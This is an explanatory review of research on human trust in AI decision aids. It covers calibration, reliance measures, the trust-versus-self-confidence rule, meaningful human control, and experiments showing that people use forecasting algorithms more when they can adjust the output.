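# Human Control and User Competence as Conditions for Trust in AI-Supported Decisions

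## What does it mean to trust an AI system that advises on a decision?

A decision aid is a computer system that recommends or predicts something while a person formally makes the decision. Lenders, courts, employers and hospitals use such systems. According to many theories of trust and many AI policies, people come to trust a decision aid when they are skilled enough to judge its advice and keep real control over what happens next. This idea combines several claims. Some are about skill and others are about control, and the claim that people will trust a system more is different from the claim that they will trust it when they should.

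*The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of an orthopaedic clinic where software predicts whether a radiograph shows a small fracture. Breaks of the scaphoid, a bone in the wrist, are notably hard to see. Suppose a clinician thinks the wrist is intact, and the software then reports a break. She has to decide whether to follow the software before she can find out whether it is right. If she follows a wrong report, the patient spends weeks in a cast unnecessarily, and if she overrides a correct one, the untreated bone may heal badly.

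### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most research starts from a definition of trust written for people who work together. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the other. Trust in this sense is a readiness to take a risk, which the person may or may not go on to take, so it arises only when the person has something to lose.

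Mayer and his co-authors also proposed three perceived qualities that lead one person to trust another: ability, benevolence (wanting to do the other person good) and integrity (keeping to principles the other person accepts). Ability is specific to a domain, so a company may trust an engineer to do a technical analysis but not to deal with an important customer. Predictability alone isn't enough for trust. If a boss punishes everyone who brings bad news, his staff can predict his reaction, and they hide bad news from him.

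Lee and See (2004) extended the idea to automated systems in *Trust in Automation*, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). For the fracture software, these would be its record on past images, whether its method suits this kind of image, and whether the clinic uses it for the job its designers intended.

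Lee and See also insisted on a sequence in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust comes early in that sequence and is a person's willingness to depend on a system under risk and uncertainty. Reliance comes at the end and is what the person does, whether she follows the advice, changes it or ignores it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and means how far it deserves to be depended on for a given task. In a recent review of the psychology, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) stress that a system can be trustworthy without people seeing it that way, and that people can see a system as trustworthy when it is not.

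Lee and See describe failures caused by trusting automation too much, which leads to misuse, and too little, which leads to disuse. Their examples of misuse are the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew them into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who missed a navigation fault for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

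Calibration is Lee and See's word for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. A person overtrusts when trust exceeds capability and distrusts when it falls short. They add two finer properties:

- Resolution is how precisely trust separates different levels of capability. A clinician who feels nearly the same about a program that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time has poor resolution.
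- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or a particular time and situation (temporal specificity). A clinician might trust the software on wrists and doubt it on ankles, or trust it less in the week after the clinic changes its X-ray machine.

More trust is therefore an improvement only for someone who trusted the system too little. Even a user whose trust is calibrated on average may have no way to tell whether a particular answer is right. A clinician may know that the software is right four times in five and trust it to exactly that degree on every image, yet have no idea which answers to reject.

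### Trust or mere reliance?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI. People rely on chairs, but it would be odd to feel betrayed when one collapses, because a chair has no obligations to anyone. Trust between people seems to involve more than predicting behaviour. The person who trusts expects the other to act from good will or to honour a commitment. AI systems, they argue, have no such motives or commitments, so what people call trust in AI is only reliance. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Everett and colleagues quote, called trust in AI "conceptual nonsense". Others add that talk of trustworthy machines does harm by drawing attention away from the responsibilities of the people who build and sell them.

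Everett and colleagues answer that what AI is and how people treat it are separate questions. People apply social rules to computers and attribute personalities to them. In a preprint by Landes, Claessens and Everett, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is decent evidence about how people think, although two of the preprint's three authors also wrote the review that cites it. It does not bear on the philosophical claim about what AI is, because people can be wrong about what they are dealing with. But the two positions are compatible. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to a party "perceived to act and react with volition". Because this requires only that people perceive volition, psychologists can study the attitude without deciding whether it makes sense.

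Another possible reply is that the attitude may be directed at people after all. Lee and See point out that the training and regulation behind the engineering profession lead people to trust engineers they have never met. A clinician who says she trusts the software may mean that she trusts the company that built it or the hospital committee that bought it.

The dispute affects measurement mainly by changing what counts as a correct level of trust. Researchers can compare trust in the fracture software with an error rate and call it too high or too low if trust means expecting the software to perform, but not if it means believing that the software has integrity. Existing instruments mix the two meanings. Everett and colleagues note that one widely used 12-item scale includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" without separating them. A similar difficulty affects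 the trust game, a laboratory exercise in which one player sends money to a partner who decides how much to send back. Researchers have put AI systems in the partner's role, but an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does, so it is unclear how to interpret a generous transfer to one. For a decision aid with a narrow task, the thin notion of trust, a willingness to depend, seems good enough, because calibrating trust doesn't require the software to have motives.

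### Asking people and watching them

One way to measure trust is to have people rate statements such as "I am confident in the system". Everett and colleagues list twelve questionnaires that do this, ranging from 3 to 40 items. Benk and colleagues doubt that the resulting numbers mean much by themselves. If the average clinician gives a program 5 out of 7 and it is right 80% of the time, nobody can tell whether that is too much trust without a model that links points on the scale to error rates and stakes. Nor does anyone know whether the step from 4 to 5 equals the step from 5 to 6, or whether a 5 means the same when a mistake causes a delay as when it causes a death. Questionnaires are useful for showing that one group reports more trust than another, but they don't show whether either group's trust is calibrated to the system's reliability.

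One 16-item questionnaire in the list treats a feeling of control over the system's functions and an understanding of how the system works as components of trust. If researchers used its total score and found that control or knowledge raises trust, their finding would partly result from how the questionnaire defines trust.

Researchers can also judge trust by watching what people do with the advice. This doesn't depend on how well people know their own minds, but people may use or ignore a system for many reasons other than trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or who judge that the effort outweighs the benefit. Operators' confidence in their own ability also matters. People may also use a system they don't trust. The German research institute bidt, in *The concept of trust in interdisciplinary research on human-AI interaction*,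 describes an employee who has to produce a promotional video by the next morning, doesn't know how, and publishes whatever an AI tool generates. Mayer and colleagues made the same point earlier about trust between people when they noted that an employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him.

Studies also find that people's stated trust in an AI system can differ from their reliance on it, in both directions. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people say they trust an AI system and then don't use it. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation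 caught 53.4% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. This is only one condition of one old laboratory study, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring carelessness from a questionnaire.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show who does this well. In 20 of the experiments, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, often doing tasks outside their expertise, so the conclusion rests mostly on evidence from people with little skill and little at stake.

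### One hundred radiographs

Counting how often people follow advice can also mislead. In an invented example, two clinicians, A and B, read the same 100 radiographs. For each image, they answer "fracture" or "no fracture", see the software's answer, and then give a final answer. The software is right on 80 images, and each clinician alone is right on 70.

Each clinician agrees with the software on 60 images, and 55 of those shared answers are right. They disagree on the other 40. Since there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right each time, and the software is right on 25 of these images and the clinician on 15. If neither clinician changes an answer that the software shares, the number of final answers each gets right depends only on the 40 disagreements.

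Clinician A switches to the software's answer on 20 of the 25 images where it is right and on 5 of the 15 where it is wrong, which gives her 55 + 20 + 10 = 85 right answers. Clinician B switches on 15 of the 25 and on 10 of the 15, which gives 55 + 15 + 5 = 75.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the software | 85 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Switches to the software after disagreement | 25 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
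| Switches when the software is right | 20 of 25 (80%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Keeps own answer when the software is wrong | 10 of 15 (67%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Right after disagreement | 30 of 40 (75%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Right overall | 85 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

The top two rows measure the amount of reliance and are identical. The next two measure its quality. Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced these quality measures in 2023 as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on people's judgements of their own competence, uses both.

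Ignoring the software gives 70 right answers, and always obeying it gives 80. Picking the right side in every disagreement would give 95, because the clinician and the software share five errors. Clinician A does better than either she or the software would alone. Clinician B does worse than the software, and if he had chosen at random which 25 disagreements to concede, he would have averaged about 76, so his judgement of the advice adds nothing. Always obeying would give a better score than his without requiring any judgement, which is why Raees and Papangelis refuse to call such compliance appropriate reliance even when it produces good results.

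Researchers count these cases in different ways. Under the older method, the five shared errors count as over-reliance because the person ended up with the software's wrong answer. Schemmer's measures exclude them because the person and the software already agreed. Clinician A therefore accepts wrong advice in 10 of 20 cases under the older method and 5 of 15 under Schemmer's, and over-reliance rates from studies that count differently are not comparable.

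Measuring how a clinician relies on AI advice requires a record of what she thought before she saw it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes such a record, because without it researchers cannot compare the joint result with the best possible combination of human and machine judgement. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided once before the advice and again after it. In a working clinic, though, the software's mark may appear as soon as the image opens. An auditor there could measure how often the clinician agreed with the software and, once the diagnoses were known, how accurate her decisions were, but couldn't tell how much of either came from her own reading of the image.

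The example also illustrates two terms common in research on decision aids. Automation bias is following a system's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when the software marks nothing and a tired clinician stops looking. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's advice when it is better than the alternative. Both terms describe tendencies, which a handful of mistakes would not establish. In disagreements with the software, Clinician A wrongly gives way 5 times and wrongly holds out 5 times, while Clinician B does each 10 times. B needs to get better at telling good advice from bad, a problem that is hard to describe as too much or too little trust. If he trusted the software more in every case, he would reject less good advice but accept more bad advice, and if he trusted it less, the reverse would happen.

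### Skill, knowledge, confidence and control

What might turn B into A? "Competence" is a tempting answer, but the word covers at least three things.

Task skill is the ability to make the decision well without the aid. Both clinicians in the example are right 70 times in 100 on their own, so this measure of skill can't explain the difference between them. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can do and where they fail. Clinician A, for example, may know that the software struggles with images of old, healed breaks, and discount its advice on them. Self-confidence is a person's own estimate of their task skill, and it may be wrong. If a clinician is right 70 times in 100 but believes she is right 90 times, it is sensible, given that belief, for her to override software that is right 80 times. She looks averse to algorithms, but accurate information about the software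 would not correct her mistake, which is about her own skill.

*Knowing About Knowing* makes that last point in its full title, which states that an illusion of competence can hinder appropriate reliance. But confidence can also be useful. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) summarises earlier findings that confident people stick with their own answers more, particularly when those answers are right. If a clinician is more confident about the images she reads correctly, she can use that confidence to sort the 40 disagreements. Experiments often blur these distinctions. According to Raees and Papangelis, researchers mostly measure expertise through self-reports, which seems closer to measuring self-confidence than skill.

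Control can similarly be formal or effective. Formal control is the right to change or reject the system's output. Effective control is that right plus the time, information, skill and authority to use it well. Clinician B has full formal control, since he was free to reject the ten wrong readings he accepted. A clinician with twenty seconds per image, no access to the patient's history and a department head who questions every override has the same formal control but much less effective control. Philosophers and lawyers also use a stricter term, meaningful human control, which requires that a system's behaviour respond to the relevant human reasons and that people can trace that behaviour to someone who understands it.

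## Why would trust depend on the user's skill and control?

One early theory of how skill and trust interact comes from factory control rooms, where an operator supervises automatic controllers and can switch to manual control at any time. In 1992 Lee and Moray suggested that her choice depends on her trust in the controllers and her self-confidence in running the process by hand. Their 1994 follow-up article put the idea in its usual form, which is that people generally use the automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and take over when the reverse is true.

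### Trust versus self-confidence

The evidence came from a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a doctoral thesis with the same title as the 1994 article, describes four experiments. Operators rated their trust and self-confidence over a series of trials, and Lee compared these ratings with how much the operators used each controller.

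In the first experiment, a fault took several trials to have its full effect on trust, whether it was brief or continuous. In the second, Lee fitted a time-series model, which predicts an operator's present use of a controller partly from what happened on earlier trials. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing preference together accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use of the three controllers. That is a very close fit for a psychological model, but the figures overstate the role of trust a little, because they include the personal preferences and because part of the fit comes from people's tendency to go on doing what they were doing. In the third experiment, which used different faults, the model still described the operators' behaviour, and the personal preferences corresponded to operators' general attitudes to automation.

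A simplified version of the rule can be illustrated with invented ratings out of 10. The operator uses the automation when T − S + B is greater than zero, where T is trust, S is self-confidence and B is personal preference, which is positive for someone who likes automation.

Suppose an operator with no standing preference for automatic or manual control rates her trust at 7 and her self-confidence at 5. The difference is +2, so she leaves the controller on automatic. She then takes a course in manual control, and her self-confidence rises to 8. Her trust is still 7, but the difference is now −1, so she switches to manual. A colleague who now has the same ratings but a 2-point preference for automation would stay on automatic, because −1 + 2 = +1.

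An observer who counted how often the operator used the controller might conclude that the course had damaged her trust in it, while a questionnaire would find no change. Neither measure would show whether she was right to switch to manual control. If the controller handles 80% of disturbances well and the course raised her own rate from 60% to 85%, she was right to switch. If the course raised her rate only to 65% but made her confident enough to switch anyway, the plant now runs worse. In 1994, Lee and Moray advised designers to help operators match their self-confidence to their real ability, just as their trust should match the machine's ability.

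So skill isn't a condition for trust in this theory. Training mainly raises operators' confidence in their own manual control, which reduces their reliance on automation unless their trust in it changes too. An operator who understands pasteurisation can tell when a controller is drifting and when an odd reading is harmless, so training may lower her trust in a poor controller and raise it in a good one. Someone who can rescue a batch by hand also risks less by leaving it to the machine, and might use the automation more after training even if her opinion of it hasn't changed.

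Skilled people may not correct their own misplaced trust. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, so an expert who trusts a controller too much may seldom check for errors, even when able to spot them.

The rule needs adapting before it applies to decision aids. A plant operator hands a task to the machine until she takes it back, whereas a clinician reading an X-ray keeps the decision and compares the software's answer with her own. For the clinician, the natural version of the rule is to follow the software when she trusts its answer more than her own. Suppose her trust in the fracture software is a steady 7, while her confidence in herself is 9 on clear images and 4 on blurred ones. She will keep her own answer on the clear images and follow the software on the blurred ones, so she uses the advice selectively without knowing where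 the software fails. This helps only if her confidence tracks her accuracy and the software doesn't also fail on the blurred images.

The rule may also apply to trust in people. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared trust in automation with trust in human partners, again in simulated process control. In the first of its two experiments, trust was related to how people allocated tasks in a similar way in both cases, but less strongly with human partners. All of this evidence is old and comes from simulations, where a wrong choice spoiled no real batch, and the controllers were very different from software that writes out reasons for its advice. The evidence supports the general idea that people compare the machine with themselves, but it doesn't show how strongly they do so with a modern decision aid.

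### Does control replace trust or create it?

Mayer and colleagues define trust in a way that applies whether or not the trusting person can control the other party, which is awkward for anyone who thinks control is a condition for trust. By their definition, a clinician who accepts the software's reports only because she can overrule each of them shows little trust, since that control leaves her with little need for it.

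Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he distrusts because the manager's threat of punishment removes most of the risk. They also treat trust and control as alternatives within a company. When a firm moves to self-directed teams, managers can no longer watch everyone, so trust has to replace supervision.

Their model also separates trust from perceived risk, and both affect whether a person goes ahead. An override button could work entirely by lowering perceived risk, so that more clinicians would agree to use the software without trusting it more.

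Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, distinguish strict trust, which is trust in the other party's own competence and willingness, from the global trust a person needs, all things considered, before relying on that party's action. Control is antagonistic to strict trust, but it contributes to global trust by supplying a guarantee where strict trust falls short. It can even increase strict trust if it makes the other party more willing or more effective. They add that control can also make the other party less reliable. For instance, an employee who resents surveillance may do only what the checks cover.

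The effect of control depends on what it changes. Castelfranchi and Falcone separate control that aims to prevent mistakes from control that limits the damage after a mistake. A manager who tells a clerk that she will review his files tomorrow is trying to prevent mistakes, and the clerk may work more carefully. A clinician who can override fracture-detection software normally limits damage, because she can stop a wrong report from reaching the patient but her review doesn't change the software's error rate.

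Her control can improve the software only if her corrections reach someone who can change it. If the vendor reviews the overrides, finds that the software misreads old healed breaks, and fixes the fault, she has good reason to trust the software itself more. Preventive control can still influence the people around the software, since a vendor that expects audits or lawsuits has a motive to test more carefully before release.

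The 100 radiographs in the previous section show how much damage-limiting control depends on the user. The software alone made 20 errors. Clinician A and Clinician B each overruled it 15 times. Ten of A's overrides corrected a wrong report and five replaced a right one, so she finished with 15 errors. B corrected five wrong reports and replaced ten right ones, so he finished with 25. Both might feel safer being able to overrule the software, but B's patients would have done better if he had not been able to. Control can reduce the risk a person perceives while increasing the real risk, and a study that measured only B's feelings about the software would miss this.

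People also have to trust the control. Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that checks require trust in the checking mechanism, in whoever operates it and sometimes in an authority behind it. *Toward a Generic Model of Trust for Electronic Commerce* (Tan and Thoen, 2000) builds this into a model of online trade, where trust in a transaction combines trust in the other party with trust in the mechanisms that make sure the deal goes through. A buyer who knows nothing about a foreign seller may still pay if she trusts a bank to hold the money until the goods arrive. Similarly, a clinician who is allowed to override an AI recommendation will have no confidence in that right if she expects her department head to reverse every override.

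Some writers think that trying to build trust through control rests on a misunderstanding of trust. Nissenbaum (1999) argued in *Can Trust be Secured Online?* that one vision of a secured internet would not favour trust or trustworthiness, because its supporters had misunderstood what trust is. The objection is strongest where control is complete, because people have no need to trust when a guarantee removes every risk.

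Knowledge, and therefore skill, also reduces the need for trust. *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, by Barrett-Taylor and Byrne, quotes the ethicist Karoline Reinhardt, who notes that transparency reduces the need for trust by reducing uncertainty. A clinician who could verify each report at a glance wouldn't need to trust the software at all. But few users of decision aids come close to this. Hospitals buy such software partly because clinicians can't double-check everything, and users with only partial skill and control still face plenty of risk, so they still need trust.

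### The organisation around the machine

In the theories above, a user trusts a machine or some other single party. Another view is that trust belongs to a larger relationship that includes the people who built, bought and maintain the system.

Trust in a machine can recover without any change in the user's skill or control. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper on military command from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reports that French parachute regiments lost confidence after the army introduced machines to pack parachutes. The army then made the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute picked at random from those the machine had packed, which helped restore confidence. The soldiers had gained no skill at packing and no control over the machine, but they now knew that someone familiar with it would risk his life on it, and that the supervisor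 had a strong reason to maintain it. The story rests on one interview with a retired French colonel, so it is more an illustration than a finding.

Balis and O’Neill divide trust in military AI into five "trust points":

- the purpose for which the armed forces use the system
- the data that goes in
- the way the system and the people around it process that data
- the output
- the wider organisation that uses it

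Balis and O'Neill describe the points of trust as multiplicative, so that zero trust at any one of them means zero trust overall. In Tan and Thoen's model, by contrast, faith in the controls can presumably make up for doubts about the other party. If the parts of trust add up, a clinician with no faith in the software's output may still use it because she has complete faith in her ability to override it. If they multiply, her overall trust is zero despite her faith in the override. Balis and O'Neill offer no measurements to support multiplication, and it is probably best to read it as a figurative way of saying that every part is necessary.

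They also reject meaningful human control as the usual remedy for public unease about military AI. Missile and cyber defence can require faster reactions than any operator has. People who nominally oversee a system may have no real control because they are unfamiliar with the circumstances and the processes that produce their information. The system may also determine what they see without showing what it has left out, and so partly determine their decision in advance.

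The American Patriot missile system shot down a friendly aircraft by mistake. The military then put humans back into part of the decision, but another shootdown followed. The human check failed in that case, but it may still have been useful, since nobody knows how many other mistakes it prevented. NASA has been cited as an example of too much control. Because it worried about system failure, it made little use of its early Mars rovers' autonomous abilities and had large teams of engineers micromanage them.

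Balis and O'Neill want commanders to understand their systems well enough to work with them and challenge them, and they want armies to change their training, careers and headquarters to support this. They accept that people may trust a system more when they can adjust how much it does by itself, but they think that adding more oversight of the technology will not prevent misuse. They drew on existing literature and on interviews from 2021 and 2022, and they did not test their framework. The paper also builds on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a defence technology company that stands to benefit if armies adopt such systems.

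In a paper for NATO's research organisation, Barrett-Taylor and Byrne of the Alan Turing Institute in London make the more basic criticism that the literature on trust in technology lacks a clear theory of the relationship between people and technology, and describes AI too vaguely to show what a person is supposed to trust. Reviews of trust in technology tend to list factors: the user's competence, understanding and expertise; the technology's reliability and transparency; and, for the context, risk and the make-up of the team. Like the philosophers who reserve the word "trust" for people, Barrett-Taylor and Byrne would say that a parachutist relies on the parachute and trusts those who made, maintained and packed it.

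They also object that researchers usually treat distrust as an obstacle and the user as someone who must be made to conform. This matters for the claim about skill because an organisation that counts training as successful only when trust goes up will see it as a failure of the training when a well-trained user concludes that the system is bad.

Their alternative is to map the people, components and beliefs that make up a system at a particular moment, then interview users about which parts they trust. They report no results. The complaint also seems a bit overstated, because Yang and Wibowo's review, which they discuss, already includes organisational and social factors. As they accept, any such map depends on who draws it, so it can show where people place their trust but not whether they place it well. Still, this approach could reveal concerns that a rating of "the system" would miss.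 For example, a clinician may think the software is accurate but suspect that the hospital bought it to cut staff, and training in reading X-rays would not address that suspicion.

### Tracking and tracing

Much of Balis and O'Neill's criticism applies to a loose version of meaningful human control, in which some person supervises the machine. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter version in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person has the control needed for responsibility when her action comes from a decision process that is her own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for systems that involve both people and machines.

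They call the first condition tracking. The system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Suppose a clinic thinks a missed fracture is five times as bad as an unnecessary cast, and the software has two possible settings:

| | Missed fractures | False alarms | Total errors | Harm, counting each miss as five |
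|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 52 |
| Setting 2 | 2 | 24 | 26 | 34 |

A vendor that wanted the highest accuracy figure would ship Setting 1. The software would then fail to track the clinic's reasons, even if every clinician could override every report. With Setting 2, it would track those reasons better, whether or not anyone intervened. A right to intervene is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for tracking.

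The other condition, tracing, requires being able to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may justly hold her responsible for those effects.

This condition already requires competence. A hospital can't meet it just by naming a clinician as responsible for the software's reports. If she doesn't know that the software fails on old breaks, its mistake will be traced to someone who couldn't have foreseen it, and blaming her would be unfair. Her right to override the software doesn't change that, because she has no way of knowing when to use it.

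However, the competent person doesn't have to be the user. It could be an engineer, or the doctor who chose the software for the hospital. Tracing therefore supports the claim that someone competent must be responsible for a system, but not the stronger claim that every user must be skilled. Even the weaker requirement may be hard to meet. The engineer may know how the software fails but never see a patient, and the clinicians who treat the patients may not know about those failures. Some hospitals may employ no one who understands both what the system can do and what its use may lead to, as the condition requires.

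Both conditions concern who controls a system and who answers for it, not whether people trust it. A system could meet both and still frighten patients who know nothing about its design, while a popular app could be widely trusted despite meeting neither. The claim that meaningful human control will make people trust AI adds a psychological prediction to an ethical requirement, and that prediction needs its own evidence.

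### Five claims to test

These theories support at least five claims, and some could be true while others are false. "Skill" in the table covers both task skill and AI literacy, which researchers have to test separately.

| Claim | Why it might hold | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill raises trust | A capable user risks less, because she can recover from the system's errors | Training leaves ratings of trust unchanged or lowers them |
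| Skill calibrates trust | A capable user can tell good advice from bad | Skilled users accept as much wrong advice, and reject as much right advice, as beginners |
| Control raises trust | An override lowers the risk, or users' corrections improve the system | People use the system more but think no better of it |
| Control improves decisions | Users remove the system's errors | Users overrule right answers at least as often as wrong ones |
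| Each works only with the other | Skill can't change a decision without control, and control without skill changes it blindly | Skill has the same effect with or without control, and control has the same effect on skilled and unskilled users |

For decisions, part of the last claim is true by definition, because someone who can't change the output, directly or through anyone else, can't improve it, however skilled she is. But trust doesn't depend on control in this way. An off-duty pilot travelling as a passenger has no control over the plane and may still have excellent grounds for trusting the autopilot.

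Testing the rest of the claim requires studies that vary skill and control together. Without an override, clinicians A and B would each pass on the software's 80 right answers. With one, A gets 85 right and B gets 75, so the average is still 80. A study that reported only the average would find that control makes no difference, even though the override improves A's results and worsens B's.

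## Do users trust AI advice more when they can change it?

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could alter its output. A year earlier, they had found that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they have seen it beat a human forecaster. The published article has three experiments. Their earlier manuscript also includes a fourth, about airline passengers, which seems to have moved to the article's supplement.

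In most of the experiments, participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real American high-school students on a standardised maths test. For each student they saw nine facts, such as the family's socio-economic status, the student's favourite subject and how many of the student's friends were not going to college. A statistical model built from data on thousands of students was also available, and it used only the same nine facts. The researchers told all participants that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

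In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, participants earned a $5 bonus if their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentiles or less. The bonus fell by $1 for each additional 5 percentiles of error, so anyone who was off by more than 25 received no bonus.

Before starting, most of the 288 participants had to choose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for all 20 students. Among those who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule the model completely on 10 of the 20 students. A fourth group didn't have to choose, but saw the model's forecast for every student and used it as much or as little as they liked.

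All three groups with some control forecast more accurately and earned more than the group with the fixed model. They did better because more of them used the model, not because they were better forecasters. Working without it led to large errors.

### How little control is enough?

In the next experiment, 816 people did the same task online. Of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. When people could adjust each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%. Lowering the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 therefore made no detectable difference. With about 200 people in each group, there could still be a real gap of up to about 12 points between those two limits, but that would be proportionally much smaller than the cut in control.

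Being able to adjust a forecast by two percentiles gives people very little control. Someone who moved every forecast two percentiles in the right direction would reduce the average error from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles at best, which would not change their bonus under the payment rule. So the hope of correcting the model's mistakes can't explain much of the rise from 47% to 68%, unless people badly misjudged how much two percentiles could help. Limiting the damage from bad advice is also an unlikely explanation, since an adjustment this small would prevent almost none of it.

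Dietvorst and his co-authors conclude that people want some control over the forecast, but not necessarily more of it. The adjustments people made fit this conclusion. Those who could move forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 5.0 on average. Those who could move them by up to 2 moved them by only 1.3, although the first group's average suggests they would use nearly all of their allowance. Being allowed to adjust the forecasts seems to have mattered more than the adjustments themselves.

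Another possibility is that people disliked how the researchers framed the choice. People who chose a fixed model had to accept that their own judgement would count for nothing on all 20 students, and allowing them even small changes removed that condition. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Simmons advised organisations not to present algorithms as all or nothing. If framing explains the result, adding another control to a decision aid may have no benefit when its users already make the final decision.

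### Why limits on adjustment can help

In the airline experiment in the earlier manuscript, two kinds of control were about equally popular, but one led to slightly better forecasts. The 1,040 participants estimated how American states ranked from 1 to 50 by number of departing air passengers, and could choose to use a model that was off by 4.3 ranks on average. When they could not change the model, 47% chose it, compared with 75% when they could adjust every forecast by up to 5 ranks and 77% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. Those who could overrule 10 forecasts did slightly worse overall than those with the 5-rank limit, and no better than those with the fixed model.

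Part of the reason is the size of the changes. On the ten forecasts they could alter, people with unlimited overrides moved the model's answer by 4.2 ranks on average, and people with the 5-rank limit moved it by 1.8. Suppose a model's forecast is off by 4 ranks. Moving it in the wrong direction increases the error by the full size of the move. Moving it in the right direction improves the forecast only if the move is less than 8 ranks, because a larger move overshoots by more than the original error. A limit caps how much a bad change can increase the error, while still allowing small changes in the right direction that reduce it.

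However, the size of the changes is only part of the explanation. Some people in the overruling group chose not to use the model, and they forecast unusually badly even compared with others who worked alone, perhaps because they were careless. Another group, which saw the model's forecast for every state and could change all of them freely, did better than the people who could overrule ten forecasts.

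The two-stage experiment described below gives cleaner evidence. In the second round of student forecasts, the researchers randomly offered people either limited or unlimited adjustment of the model's forecasts. Everyone could also use the model unchanged or ignore it. People offered limited adjustment made smaller errors than those offered unlimited adjustment. Among those who chose to adjust, the average error was 17.9 percentiles with the limit and 20.3 without it. People who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2, and people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5.

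This advantage probably depends on the user having no information that the model lacks. The participants saw the same nine facts as the model, so they had few good reasons to change its forecasts by much. Dietvorst and colleagues mention research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments reduced forecasting errors, while their small ones were unnecessary. A buyer who knows that a factory has just closed needs to be able to make a large change to a forecast.

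### More use without more trust?

Choosing the model in these experiments is a form of reliance, but the participants also rated their confidence in the model's forecasts and in their own, which comes closer to measuring trust. In the two published experiments above and the airline experiment, Dietvorst and his co-authors found no "interesting differences" in these ratings between people who could change the model and people who couldn't. Control made people much more likely to use the model, but apparently not more confident in it. Participants gave the ratings at the end, on a scale with only five points, so the ratings could have missed a small difference.

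The two-stage experiment provides more support for an effect on trust. In the first stage, 818 online participants made ten forecasts using a randomly assigned method. Half had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. The participants rated the method, learned how accurate their forecasts had been, and then chose a method for ten more.

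People who could adjust the forecasts were clearly more satisfied with the method, and those who could change them by only 10 percentiles were as satisfied as those who could change them freely. People who could make adjustments also had more confidence in the model than in themselves, while people who had to accept the forecasts had more confidence in themselves. In the second round, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it without changes, compared with 12% of those who had not.

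The groups differed in experience as well as control, so these apparent effects on trust may not be due to control alone. The people without control watched the model's forecasts but made none of their own and got no feedback on how well they could do the task. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made these participants think better of their own judgement. The others had to decide on each forecast and then saw how large the errors were, so they may have come to respect the model because they had learned that the task was difficult. In the earlier experiments, people with a fixed model still made their own forecasts, and the ratings did not differ notably. This would be expected if experience of the task mattered more than control, although those participants also got no feedback before they gave their ratings.

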